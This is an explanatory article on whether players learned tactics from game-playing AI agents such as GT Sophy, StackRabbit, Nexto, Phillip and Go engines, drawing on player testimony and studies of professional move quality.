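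A difficult line can therefore be worth using in a time trial but not in a race. If a line saves 0.1 seconds when it works and loses three seconds when it fails, it has to work more than about 97% of the time to save time over a race. In a time trial only the best lap counts, so a driver who succeeds once in a hundred attempts can still benefit. Jones was right to refuse such a line in a race, even though it was faster.

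A line that works in one car may also fail in another. The 2021 version of GT Sophy used a separate agent for each combination of car and track. When Fuchs and colleagues put their agent in a car with less grip, it sometimes ran off the track in sharp corners. A player who copies a line has to adjust speed and braking point to the car, which requires some understanding of why the line works.

### The agent in *Gran Turismo 7*

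Ordinary players first raced GT Sophy in February 2023, in the newer game *Gran Turismo 7*. The game's usual computer opponents could not have shown them a new line, because they follow a fixed path taken from a human expert, as *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) explains. Sony AI then extended the agent in several steps:

| Date | Version | What players could do |
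|---|---|---|
| February to March 2023 | First release | Race it on four circuits for a limited time |
| November 2023 | 2.0 | Race it permanently, on nine tracks with more than 340 cars |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Choose its car and the track, and adjust the car's parts and tuning |
| December 2025 | 3.0 | Race it over full race weekends, in a paid add-on |

People expected players to learn from Sophy. Polyphony's president, Kazunori Yamauchi, had already called it "a teacher" when a player wrote in GTPlanet's *Hands On with Gran Turismo Sophy, GT7’s New Artificial Intelligence System* that there had perhaps never been a better teaching tool in a racing game. The player had raced it only twice, and he wrote that he wanted to spend hours studying its replays and lines, not that he had done so.

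But Sony designed the released agent mainly to be fun to race, not to show the fastest line. In the first release, according to Gamer Matters' *How's It Like Racing Against "Superhuman" AI in Gran Turismo 7*, three of the four agents started ahead of the player in slower cars, while the fastest started behind. Players could choose between three difficulty levels. Peter Wurman, who led the project, says in GTPlanet's *What's Next for Gran Turismo Sophy?* (2023) that many players asked for a way to reduce the agent's skill further, and that making it slow in a human way was harder than it seemed. Someone racing an easier version may be following a line that is neither the agent's best nor one a good human would choose.

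Apart from Gallo's lap, the evidence that GT Sophy changed human driving consists of testimony. When GTPlanet asked Wurman for the most interesting data from the first release, he talked about fitting the agent into the game and finding combinations of cars that made races fun, but did not mention any change in how players drove. Sony AI's history of the project up to July 2026 gives the number of cars and tracks, but no lap times or player studies from the years after the release. In that history, Sony AI researcher Alisa Devlic says it "would be great" if players and the agent continuously learned from each other.

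Sony could probably measure whether players learned lines from the agent, because it added the agent to different tracks at different times. It added it to Brands Hatch in October 2024, for example, and to Interlagos in January 2025. If players did learn from it, lap times in the same car should have improved more at Brands Hatch than at Interlagos between those dates, especially among players who often raced against the agent. Sony could also check these players' recorded laps to see whether they had moved their braking points towards the agent's.

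Such a study would have to allow for changes to the game. An update to *Gran Turismo Sport* altered the cars' handling enough to change the lap times that Fuchs and colleagues' agent and its human rivals could achieve. *Gran Turismo 7* has also kept changing, and Harrison-Lord (2026) announced another major update in *Gran Turismo 7 Spec IV update Part 1 releases 15th October*.

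## Bots and engines open to every player: Tetris, Rocket League and Melee

Anyone can use the Tetris program StackRabbit for free and as often as they like, whereas OpenAI Five was open to the public for only four days. Players can use StackRabbit to review their games by checking where a piece should go. Hobbyists and students have also built strong opponents for other games, such as Nexto for the car-football game Rocket League and Phillip for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee. Players should have had a good chance to learn from all three programs, but few have said which tactics they took from them. StackRabbit contributed to the most famous human feat in Tetris, but a new way of pressing the buttons contributed more.

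### How StackRabbit chooses a placement

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall into a field 10 columns wide and 20 rows high. Full rows disappear, and the game ends when a new piece has no room. Competitive players still use the version that Nintendo released in 1989 for its NES console. On its lowest level, clearing four rows at once with the long bar earns 1,200 points, while clearing them one at a time earns 160. Players therefore keep one column, usually the rightmost, empty for the bar.

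Greg Cannon's Tetris bot StackRabbit relies mainly on search. It did not learn by self-play, since the game has no opponent. *Nintendo Tetris AI Revisited* explains the general method for a different bot. That bot lists every place where the current piece could land. For each of these, it tries every place for the next piece, which the game shows in advance. It then scores all the resulting boards and makes the first of the two moves that led to the best one.

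The method works only if the scores are good. Cannon improved StackRabbit's scores with value iteration, which rates a board by what a good player could do from it:

*V*(*b*) = average over the next pieces of the highest available [*r* + *V*(*b*′)]

Here *b* is the current board, *b*′ is the board after a placement, and *r* is the immediate reward, such as points. The program starts with rough guesses for all the values, recalculates each from the others, and repeats this until they stop changing much. A 200-cell field has far too many possible boards for this, so a program has to simplify them, for example by recording only the height of each column.

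### Reviewing one placement

Cannon's web page lets a player draw a board and ask for the best placements. The next example is invented and uses a much simpler score than StackRabbit's, but it shows what a player can learn from such an answer. The first nine columns have these heights, and the tenth is empty:

4 5 4 2 2 2 4 5 4

The current piece is a T and the next is a square. The penalty score adds one point for each step of height between neighbouring columns and ten for each empty cell with something on top of it. Most players would consider laying the T flat in the dip in the middle, but they could also stand it upright against the left wall.

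| | T flat in the dip | T upright at the left wall |
|---|---|---|
| Heights after the T | 4 5 4 3 4 3 4 5 4 | 7 6 4 2 2 2 4 5 4 |
| Penalty after the T | 8 | 9 |
| Heights after the best place for the square | 4 5 6 6 4 3 4 5 4 | 7 6 4 4 4 2 4 5 4 |
| Covered empty cells | 1 | 0 |
| Final penalty | 18 | 9 |

Placing the T flat looks slightly better at first, but it leaves no two neighbouring columns at the same height, so the square has to cover an empty cell. Placing it upright makes an ugly tower but keeps the dip free for the square. A player who sees this comparison can learn to check, on any board, whether the next piece will still have a flat place to land.

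The upright T is also much harder to execute, because it has to move five columns to the left while it falls about 14 rows. From level 29 on, a piece falls one row per frame at 60 frames a second, so the player has about 14 frames. Holding the button down moves a piece ten times a second, so five moves take at least 25 frames. A very fast tapper who presses 20 times a second needs at least 13 frames and has almost no margin. At 30 presses a second, the fastest the game accepts, nine frames are enough. On level 18, where a piece takes three frames to fall one row, all three speeds are fast enough. The best placement therefore depends on how fast the player can press, and an engine that assumes perfect execution can recommend a move that loses the game.

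### What players say about such advice

One good amateur noticed this difference while watching StackRabbit play. In a comment on the MetaFilter thread *If Charlie Brown Played Tetris, Would He Be a Block Head* (MollyRealized, 2021), the player estimated that they would have made the same decision about 80% of the time, but said StackRabbit made moves that needed perfect timing much more readily. The player also said that failing to put a piece where they meant to ended far more games than choosing the wrong place. If that is typical, a review engine helps with the less common cause of lost games.

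In the forum thread *Feedback software*, another player doubted that this kind of program would help much. People could waste a lot of time working out why "a semi-arbitrary AI" rated a placement poorly, the player argued, when strong Tetris depends on instinct and experience. There are also so many combinations of board and piece that a player will rarely meet the same one again. This objection applies more to memorising answers than to looking for a pattern across many of them, such as the flat landing place in the example.

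*BetaTetris*, a later review tool trained by reinforcement learning, deals with some of these problems. For many moves, it shows how likely it would be to choose each placement, so a player can tell a close decision from a clear mistake. For other moves, it shows where to hold the piece before the next one appears in the preview, and how to adjust for each of the seven pieces that could come. Players can also choose how much risk the tool should take for points.

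BetaTetris evaluates boards less accurately if it would not have reached them itself, and beginners are the most likely to ask about such boards. It does generalise to some strange positions. For example, it can fairly consistently clear a checkerboard pattern at level 29 speed, though it never saw that pattern in training. It trained for a tournament format in which the pieces speed up again at level 39 and the game stops at level 49, so its advice may be too greedy for someone who wants to survive as long as possible.

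Tetris is unusually well suited to testing whether such advice changes play, because StackRabbit can also score games played before it existed. Anyone could use championship recordings to compare how often players chose the placement it rates highest before and after its release. New button techniques would confound that comparison, because they spread during the same years and changed which placements were practical. A separate scene of players who only hold the button down was emerging in 2022, and their games would make a fairer comparison. Nobody seems to have published such a count, so there is very little evidence that Tetris players stack differently because of StackRabbit.

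### StackRabbit's run to level 237

StackRabbit became famous for a single game that Cannon posted in 2021. It scored 102,252,920 points and reached level 237 in about an hour and five minutes, Gizmodo reported, before the game crashed. The human record at the time was a little over 1.6 million. According to Nintendo Life (2022), Cannon had removed all limits on StackRabbit's reaction time and button technique, but it still had to respond to the pieces as they came.

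The crash comes from the way the game adds up points. After a line clear on level *L*, the game adds the basic award *L* + 1 times instead of multiplying it. Once the score passes 999,999, the game also resets it to that number after every addition. According to *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, from level 155 the calculation can take longer than one video frame. The routine that runs at the end of each frame then interrupts it and may overwrite memory that the game still needs. When the game resumes, it may start reading its instructions from the wrong place.

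StackRabbit got past level 155 because Cannon used a version of the game with modified scoring. The tournament player biggiemac42 wrote in *Celebrating the first NES Tetris game crash* that this modification gave the community misconceptions about the crash for a long time. A human playing the original game could make it crash more than 80 levels earlier than the video suggested.

Hamilton (2024), in *After almost 40 years, someone finally beat ‘Tetris’*, nevertheless gives StackRabbit much of the credit for players' later efforts to crash the game. Its runs showed that specific events could cause a crash, such as clearing a certain number of lines at once. People then worked out the conditions for the original version and made a large spreadsheet of the levels and moves most likely to crash it. Hamilton says this led Willis Gibson, a 13-year-old who plays as Blue Scuti, to try to crash the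 game.

Some of this knowledge was older than StackRabbit. biggiemac42 points out in *Looking Beyond the NES Tetris Game Crash* that Mike Birken published an analysis of the game's code in 2014 that described the crash and a way to switch it off. Another person had made a video of a game that reached the end of level 255 without switching off the crash, by choosing the inputs frame by frame. StackRabbit's video probably interested many more players in the crash, and it prompted them to map it properly.

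The video also gave players names for the late levels, and they still call level 146 "Dusk" and level 148 "Charcoal". From level 138 the game reads its colours from the wrong part of memory, which makes some levels so dark that the pieces almost vanish. These are all facts about the game that players learned from StackRabbit's run and the work that followed, not tactics for placing pieces.

### Rolling and the race of December 2023

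People had to survive level 29 before they could get anywhere near level 155, and they learned to do it without a machine. In 1990 Thor Aackerlund was already tapping the button very fast instead of holding it down. Younger players revived this technique, called hypertapping, and reached level 35 by 2018, according to Hamilton. Late in 2020, a 14-year-old known as Cheez revealed a faster technique, called rolling. The player rests a thumb lightly on the button and drums the fingers of the other hand on the back of the controller. Each finger pushes the button up into the thumb, so five fingers give five presses in quick succession.

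Players could not have learned rolling from StackRabbit, because the technique was public before the program's famous run and the program has no hands. Players also took a long time to master it. *Keeping Classic Tetris Interesting* (2022) describes early rollers who kept rotating pieces by accident because the controller shook, and others whose games ended when a piece moved four columns instead of five. By 2022 one player had reached level 95.

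This human invention changed the metagame far more clearly than any program did. Points from four-line clears had decided matches because nearly everyone's game ended at about level 29. Once players could survive there, a careful player could fall 400,000 points behind and still win slowly by clearing one or two lines at a time. Justin Yu, an MIT student who plays as Fractal, did this against the reigning world champion in July 2022. The organisers of a monthly tournament responded by making the pieces fall twice as fast from level 49. The world championship adopted a similar rule from level 39 in 2023.

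Yu and Gibson decided to crash the original game during their winter break in 2023. On 19 December Gibson set a score record on a modified version and got through the darkest levels. Yu took the record the next day, but lost on the Dusk level because he could barely see the pieces. He told MIT EECS's *A Tetris Space Race* that he couldn't turn up the television's brightness because his family had no universal remote. He bought one the following day and was warming up when he heard that Gibson had passed 1,000 lines.

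The safest way to crash the game was to enter level 155 by clearing exactly one line. Gibson cleared three at once and missed the opportunity. He had to keep playing without knowing when the next chance would come, and after about 45 minutes he froze the game by clearing a single line on level 157. Yu crashed his game on level 155 about two weeks later by clearing the single line that Gibson had missed.

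When MIT asked Yu why this was happening now, he credited rolling and two players' decision to try. He thought several people had been capable of it for over a year but did not want to play for 40 minutes at a time. He did not mention StackRabbit. His explanation and Hamilton's can both be right, since players learned from the spreadsheet which lines to clear, and rolling let them survive long enough to do it. But a skilled player could still have crashed the game by accident without the spreadsheet, which would have been useless to someone who died on level 29.

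In October 2024 Michael Artiaga got past level 255, after which the counter returns to zero. He used a version modified to prevent crashes.

### Nexto in Rocket League

In Rocket League, players drive rocket-powered cars and try to knock a large ball into the opponents' goal. The cars can drive up walls and fly, and much of the skill is in controlling the ball in the air. Members of the game's bot-building community trained the bot Nexto with RLGym, software that lets a learning program play many games at accelerated speed. Nexto received rewards based on factors such as its speed, its distance from the ball and where it touched the ball, so its makers built a lot of what they knew about good play into its training.

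On the project's page, *Necto*, the makers describe three versions. The first, also called Necto, played at the level of Diamond, a fairly high rank. Nexto, the second, reached about Grand Champion 1:

| Players per team | Share of players at or above Nexto's level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% |
| 2 | 0.95% |
| 3 | 0.46% |

The makers cancelled the third version because it did not improve enough, and they no longer work on the project. Other bots have since overtaken Nexto. In *RLBot*, Szczepaniak (2024) called Seer the best bot at the time and linked to a recording of it playing against professionals.

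Nexto's most noticeable tactic was to stay on the ground. Wilen, a ranked player, told WIRED that the bot rarely jumped or flipped, and that it waited for the ball to come down, caught it on the roof of the car and carried it towards the goal (quoted in Slashdot's *Cheaters Hacked an AI Bot and Beat the Rocket League Elite*). PC Gamer's *Uh oh, people are now using AI to cheat in Rocket League* notes that people can dribble brilliantly too, but that a skilled player would normally mix in some aerial moves and would not carry and flick the ball so flawlessly.

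Nexto's ground game could be a useful lesson, because it suggests that players leave the ground more often than they need to. It could also be a result of how Nexto learned. Wilen thought that nobody had programmed it to fly, or that it had not learned how. If so, its ground game would be a way around a weakness, and a human who can fly well would have less reason to copy it. Dribbling also demands constant small corrections, which an agent makes more reliably than a person.

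The closest thing to a documented case of a player copying Nexto is an impression by the YouTuber SunlessKhan. *Rocket League AI Bot Deployed By Cheaters In Ranked* reports that he pretended to be the bot in ranked matches to explore how hard it was to tell it from a person. Because he was doing an impression, this is little evidence of whether the style would have helped him win. No player seems to have described specifically how they added Nexto's dribble to their normal game, and nobody seems to have counted how often players dribbled on the ground before and after the bot's release.

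### Cheating with Nexto

Most players who wanted to practise against Nexto could do so in private matches, but its makers had blocked it from competitive online play. Around the start of 2023, someone bypassed the block, and cheaters began letting the bot play their ranked games. Kotaku reported that players had been complaining for more than a week about the bot and the game's developer, Psyonix, which they accused of doing nothing to stop it.

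PC Gamer reported that the creators of RLGym had known people might use their work to cheat, although they never intended it. They could do little about the copies already in circulation. Nexto did not get better by playing ranked games, though, since it learned only in its training environment. One of its makers told Gizmodo that building Nexto had taken an "enormous engineering effort" that others could not easily repeat. Another, Rolv, said the team had more advanced versions that it had not released.

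The episode shows a disadvantage of giving everyone a strong bot. A cheater learns nothing from it, because the bot makes all the moves. The opponents get to play a very strong dribbler, but they did not choose to, may not know that it is a bot, and lose rank for it. SunlessKhan's experiment suggests another problem, which is that if players suspect a bot whenever someone dribbles well, a person who has learned the style may be accused of cheating.

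Rolv later worked on Ripple, a bot that people can play against through a plugin. Rolv explains in *Ripple* that the bot first imitated human players so that it would act like them, and then improved by reinforcement learning. Players should find a bot like this easier to copy than Nexto, but as with AlphaStar, it would be harder to tell whether a good idea came from the machine or from the people it imitated.

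### Phillip and its successors in Melee

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a fighting game from 2001 in which players try to knock each other off a floating stage. The more damage a character has taken, the further the next hit sends it. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes an agent that became known as Phillip. Thirty times a second, the agent read the players' positions and speeds from the game's memory and chose one of 54 combinations of stick and button inputs. It gained a point for each knockout, lost one when it was knocked out, and received smaller rewards for damage.

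The researchers first trained agents against the game's own computer opponent. Some of these agents learned an odd trick: they stood near the edge, let the first of two attacks hit them, and moved so that the second missed and carried the attacker off the stage. The trick was quite clever, since it took several steps and meant taking some damage first, but it relied on an opponent that made the same mistake every time. These agents would not have challenged even a weak tournament player.

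Self-play produced a far stronger agent. After two weeks of self-play training, the researchers took Phillip to two major tournaments, where professionals played it with both sides using the character Captain Falcon. Phillip knocked out each of the ten ranked opponents listed in the paper more often than they knocked it out, with a total of 65 knockouts to 36. S2J, whom some considered the best Captain Falcon player in the world, lost by four knockouts to two. A tournament game ends after four knockouts, so most of these professionals played Phillip for the equivalent of only one or two games, which gave them little time to learn from it.

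One player did find a weakness that a human opponent would not have. When the player crouched at the edge of the stage, Phillip did not attack and eventually fell off the other side. The researchers suspected that Phillip had never encountered this behaviour because it had trained only against old copies of itself. They then trained six agents with different characters against each other, and these did not show the fault.

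Phillip reacted in 33 milliseconds, while people need more than 200. Firoiu and colleagues point out that Captain Falcon is badly suited to exploiting this, since many of his attacks take about 250 milliseconds to become dangerous. But the opponent was also Captain Falcon, so when a human started such an attack, Phillip had about 217 milliseconds left to respond, while a person would have had less than 50. A human could not copy any tactic that relied on reacting to the start of such an attack.

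When the researchers added a delay to slow the agent down, it still played fairly well at two or four frames but much worse at six to ten. *At Human Speed* (2018) studied Melee agents with human-like delays. *Project Nabla* (2022) combined large-scale self-play with recorded games by tournament players, aiming for a competent and human-like agent. Work of this kind continued into 2026, with agents that learned from recorded matches between players of Fox, widely regarded as the best character.

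Phillip impressed professionals, but their comments contain few lessons. Dustin "Gravy" White, who lost to it eight knockouts to five, told Quartz that it was "definitely godlike" and that he was not sure anyone could beat it. MIT CSAIL's *AI beats pros at Super Smash Bros* says that Phillip mixed human techniques with odd ones. There seems to be no documented case of a professional using an odd technique from Phillip or the later agents in a tournament.

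### Opponent or reviewer

A player who loses to a strong bot knows that something went wrong, but not which decision was to blame. If Nexto scores after a long dribble, the defender may have challenged too late, wasted boost ten seconds earlier or faced a perfect flick. A review engine compares different choices in the same position. Go players have used engines this way, while the professionals who trained with OpenAI's duel bot had to work out for themselves why they were losing.

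Tetris is unusually easy to review because a game consists of separate decisions. Each line takes ten squares and each piece has four, so a player averages two and a half placements per line. A game that starts on level 18 and ends on reaching level 29 has 230 lines, or about 575 placements, and an engine could check every one. In Melee, Phillip made 5,400 choices in three minutes. Firoiu and colleagues found signs that on most frames the choice hardly mattered, partly because a character cannot cancel an attack once it has started. A list of the button Phillip would press on every frame would make the few decisions that did matter hard to find.

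A better reviewer for Melee could use Phillip's critic, a second network that estimated during training how much reward the agent could expect from the current situation. Firoiu and colleagues say that such networks explained about 90% of the variation in rewards. A program could run the critic over a human match and mark the moments when the estimate suddenly fell. But the critic's estimates are based on Phillip playing on from there, so it might rate a position as safe because an agent with 33-millisecond reactions could defend it. A version of Phillip with human-like delays would give better advice, for the same reason that a Tetris engine should account for how fast its user can press buttons.

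Review also doesn't train execution. An engine can show a Tetris player that the T belongs against the left wall, but the player still has to get it there in time. Practice against an opponent trains timing and nerves along with decisions, and it quickly exposes plans that the player cannot carry out. A Rocket League player who has lost to Nexto can describe its dribble, but learning to keep the ball on the roof of the car takes months.

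## Go and chess, where the change has been measured

The quality of professional Go players' moves changed little from 1950 to 2016, then improved noticeably within a few years of the first superhuman Go programs. Researchers can show this for Go, but nothing comparable for Dota 2 or StarCraft II, because Go players have recorded their important games move by move for centuries, the rules have barely changed in modern times, and an engine far stronger than any person can now grade every recorded move.

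The main rule change has been to komi, the points that White receives for moving second. Tournaments made komi standard in the early 1950s and gradually raised it from 4.5 points to 6.5 or more. *PGD* (2022), a study of a large collection of professional games, reports that Black's win rate is 9% higher with a komi of 4.5 than with 7.5. But komi changed only a few times in 70 years, far less often than patches change Dota 2.

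### Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in a five-game match in Seoul. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver of DeepMind, whom Dharna and colleagues quote, explains that players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

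Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would choose the move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, remembers that the colleague explaining the match paused, and that the people in the room spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan.

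Silver says the move ended up winning the game and is now part of Go knowledge. The first claim may give the move too much credit. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) reports a modern engine's evaluation of the game, in which AlphaGo's chance of winning rose most at move 50.

The second claim is hard to check, because the exact position will almost certainly never occur again. Players can take only a general idea from it, such as being less afraid of the fifth line. Corner patterns are easier to copy. Silver, one of the program's creators, says that professionals now study the corner patterns of AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, and use them in top competitions. This is his testimony, but other researchers have looked for evidence of learning in millions of ordinary moves.

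### How an engine grades a move

An engine can estimate a player's chance of winning after any possible move. Suppose its own choice would give the player a 54% chance and the move the player actually made gives 51%. The player has lost three percentage points. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, turn this loss into a score for the quality of the decision:

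quality = 100% − (54% − 51%) = 97%

A player who finds the engine's move scores 100%. This score is more informative than a count of how often people and engines agree, which treats a move that loses a tenth of a point the same as one that loses 30 points.

The researchers measure novelty without an engine. They compare each game, from its first move, with all the earlier games in their collection. If earlier games began with the same nine moves but none continued with the same tenth, then move 10 is the game's new move. They subtract its number from 60, the last move they examined, so this game has a novelty score of 50. A game whose new move is move 7 scores 53. A new move can be bad, so a high novelty score doesn't mean the game was played well.

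The quality score seems to measure something that matters in games between people. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) reports that winners lost an average of 3.43 points per move and losers 3.88. It also examines a 13-year-old professional who confessed to using an engine during an online tournament game in 2020. She lost an average of 1.02 points per move in the opening of that game, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 games.

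### Better moves and newer ones

In the 2023 study, Shin and colleagues used the engine KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million decisions that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, simulating 10,000 continuations for each. Decision quality rose little for 66 years, then climbed steeply after 2016 and 2017. Novelty had been falling for decades, as one would expect when each year adds games for later ones to repeat. It then jumped as players began leaving known sequences earlier.

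New moves also became less risky. The next table, calculated from the study's regression, shows move quality in percentage points of winning chance, with the average for familiar moves before superhuman AI set to zero.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| New moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

A professional who tried a new move used to lose about 0.6 points compared with playing a familiar one. Afterwards the difference was less than 0.1 points.

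Each game has only one first new move, so becoming more inventive can directly explain only a small part of players' improvement. If the other 59 moves improved by 0.60 points each, the new move accounts for about 3% of the total gain. It may also have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players handled better, but the regression can't show this. Shin and colleagues leave open the possibility that studying with an engine made players both better and more adventurous, without either causing the other.

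Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) found the same rise in quality in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, which analysed 749,190 professional moves made around the public release of an engine. The largest gains came early in the game. According to Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, the gain in that study was over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

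### Watching AlphaGo or having an engine at home

Professionals could see AlphaGo's moves from March 2016, but for some time they had no comparable program to analyze their own. In their study of Korean professionals, Shin and colleagues used this delay to find out whether players were helped by seeing an AI's moves or by using one to analyze their own. They collected 30,995 matches among 357 players and graded 1.3 million moves from 2014 to 2020 with Leela Zero, an open-source engine released in October 2017.

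Professional Go players' average loss per move barely fell after AlphaGo's victory. It fell clearly once Leela Zero and similar programs were available. Almost all of the improvement was in the first 50 moves of a game, and there was none between moves 51 and 140.

AlphaGo had shown players only its moves. Even after DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, players had to argue about the reasons for those moves. With an engine at home, a player could see several candidate moves with a winning chance for each, try a different move, and see how the engine would respond. The player could also review a lost game to find where it went wrong.

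South Korea's military service provided a control group. Men have to serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and professionals in the army could play at most about one tournament game a month and had little opportunity to use an engine. The soldiers did not improve. Compared with them, players with access to engines reduced their average loss by 0.278 percentage points per move after October 2017. Over 25 moves that would be about seven percentage points, although the engine's percentages are based on much better play afterwards than people can manage.

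Army life might itself have held the soldiers back, but the moves of professionals who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, were not significantly worse than those of other players. This is some evidence against that explanation, but missing a year of discussion with colleagues probably did less harm in 2015, when ideas were changing slowly, than in 2018. The later soldiers may have fallen behind partly because they lacked contact with colleagues who had engines.

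The evidence that engines helped players is stronger than the evidence that watching AlphaGo did not help them. Between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release, the comparison with soldiers gives an improvement of 0.076 points, with a standard error of 0.133. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a decline of 0.18 to an improvement of 0.34, so it could have been as large as the effect after Leela Zero's release. Some of that later gain may have come from AlphaGo's games, if players needed more than a year to absorb them.

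Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from seeing an AI's reasoning rather than just its actions. But the engines that showed players this reasoning also gave them unlimited examples and corrected the players' mistakes, and the study cannot separate these benefits. Audiences for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, like Go players in 2016, had none of the three.

### Understanding or memory

In the 2023 study, Shin and colleagues tried in several ways to rule out the possibility that players scored better simply by memorising an engine's moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of human decisions that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining ones had still improved. Players' replies had also improved in positions where the opponent had just departed from the engine's preferred sequence, so that a memorised line would no longer have applied.

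The researchers also looked at moves 21 to 50. Quality rose there too, even though 99% of games have reached a sequence by move 21 that nobody in the collection had played before. Finally, they added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, to their collection. If players had been copying such games, many apparently new human moves would no longer have counted as new. But the rise in novelty hardly changed.

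These tests are good at detecting players who recite a whole game from the beginning, but less good at detecting players who have memorised patterns in part of the board. A professional can memorise a corner pattern and use it in thousands of otherwise new positions. The player may also have memorised the engine's second choice, which would count as a departure from its best move. And 600,000 moves make only about 10,000 games of 60 moves, a small sample of what an engine might show its users.

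Players in the Korean study did not improve after move 50, which is also a reason for caution about how much they understood. A general principle learned from the engine would probably have helped them in the middle of the game as well. But much of the engine's advantage there may come from calculating long fights, which a person can't copy even after understanding the idea behind them. Most likely, players learned many local patterns and some sense of when to use them, and this helped them in openings they had not seen before.

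Game records alone cannot show how much of each they learned. Measuring it would take an experiment with unfamiliar positions, such as the one in which chess grandmasters studied concepts from AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero.

### Fewer patterns and more complicated positions

Players can try more new moves and still play more alike. Suppose 100 players are split evenly among five openings, and all switch to two new ones. Their games look more novel for a while, because few earlier games used those openings, but the players now use two openings instead of five. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *The dual edges of AI* that AI advanced players' knowledge while reducing diversity, which Cerioli and colleagues summarise as convergence onto fewer patterns.

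AI was probably not the only cause of this convergence. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, and classified each by its first two moves. He measured diversity as the effective number of openings:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of games that use each opening. If players divide their games equally between two openings, *D* is 2. If they use one of them nine times in ten, *D* is about 1.4.

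By this measure, diversity peaked in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players, and reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory. Over those decades, international tournaments and then the internet merged many small communities of players into a few large ones. Good ideas could spread faster in these larger communities, and so could criticism of a move. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a popular eighth move, and professionals soon stopped playing it. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a 2026 review, therefore argues that anyone who attributes convergence to AI has to separate the effect of the program from the effect of the networks through which players received it.

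The first two moves became slightly more diverse after AlphaGo. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared. Beheim concludes that AI caused a modest and short-lived disruption, much smaller than the one in the early 1930s, when young Japanese professionals abandoned openings that had been standard for generations.

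This is consistent with the large rise in novelty, because the first two moves describe an opening only coarsely. Players can begin in the same corners as their teachers did and then play quite differently. One of the most popular families gained many continuations during the internet era and lost some of them after AlphaGo, so some of the convergence may have happened a few moves deeper in the game.

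The 2026 study by Cerioli and colleagues covers more than the opening. They divided each position into groups of stones and contested areas, and used KataGo to estimate how strongly the fate of each depended on the others. Their measure, tension, is high when many areas are unsettled at once and a single move can affect several of them. They summed it over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026.

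Tension was fairly steady until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then stayed above its old level. The paper suggests that players learned from AI to leave more of the board unresolved. A good argument against the simplest alternative, that professionals just became stronger, is that stronger amateurs have lower tension than weaker ones, because beginners get into messy fights everywhere.

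Bilalić and colleagues connect the first rise with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but these were then far too weak to teach professionals much. By their estimate, Crazy Stone was rated about 2,000, when the best human players were rated almost 4,000. Something else must have started the change, and that cause may have continued to have an effect after 2016. The study has no control group and uses only about 150 games for each four-year period, so a different mix of tournaments or nationalities could also have contributed.

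Professionals still find such positions difficult. In games that either side could still win, they made a mistake costing more than three points of territory on 4.4% of their moves, compared with 2.1% for a mixed group of AI programs. The professionals made almost no such mistakes in the first 40 moves, but late in the game they made them on nearly 15% of moves. This fits the Korean finding that the gains were in the opening.

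### Chess computers as training partners

Chess offers an older comparison, because players in some countries could buy chess computers to train with years before players in others. The machines spread in the West after 1977. Microchip shortages made them unavailable in the Soviet Union, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Mastering the Game*, and they became common there only after the Iron Curtain fell.

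In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this difference to study more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Players with access to the computers improved more, and the researchers believe this was because the computers replaced human training partners, who were often hard to find. Only players who were weaker than the available computers benefited. ERIM's *Where AI Is A Game Changer*, an earlier summary of the research, reports that those who trained with computers also played more varied moves and tried new strategies in important games.

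Players got more practice from these machines, as Arteezy did from OpenAI's duel bot. The players did not pick up nonhuman tactics, because the machines followed rules that people had written and did not learn by self-play. Computers also did not make typically human mistakes, so people who trained with them did not learn to exploit such mistakes. A Dota or Melee player who practises only against a bot may have the same weakness.

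The comparison works only if West German and Soviet players would have improved at similar rates without computers, and the two groups differed in more than their access to them. Soviet players, for example, lived through the collapse of their country as the computers arrived. The finding that computers helped only players weaker than the machines makes the explanation more convincing, since few other differences between the countries would produce that pattern.

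Neural networks have had a much less visible effect on the best chess players than on the best Go players. Bilalić and colleagues graded 11.6 million decisions in games played from 1985 to 2021 by the top 20 players, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65. The young players improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet became common, while the top players improved gradually. The top players' accuracy rose with the strength of the best engine (a correlation of 0.75), but two things that both rise over 36 years will usually be correlated. Bilalić and colleagues found no jump in any group that they could attribute to the neural engines of the late 2010s.

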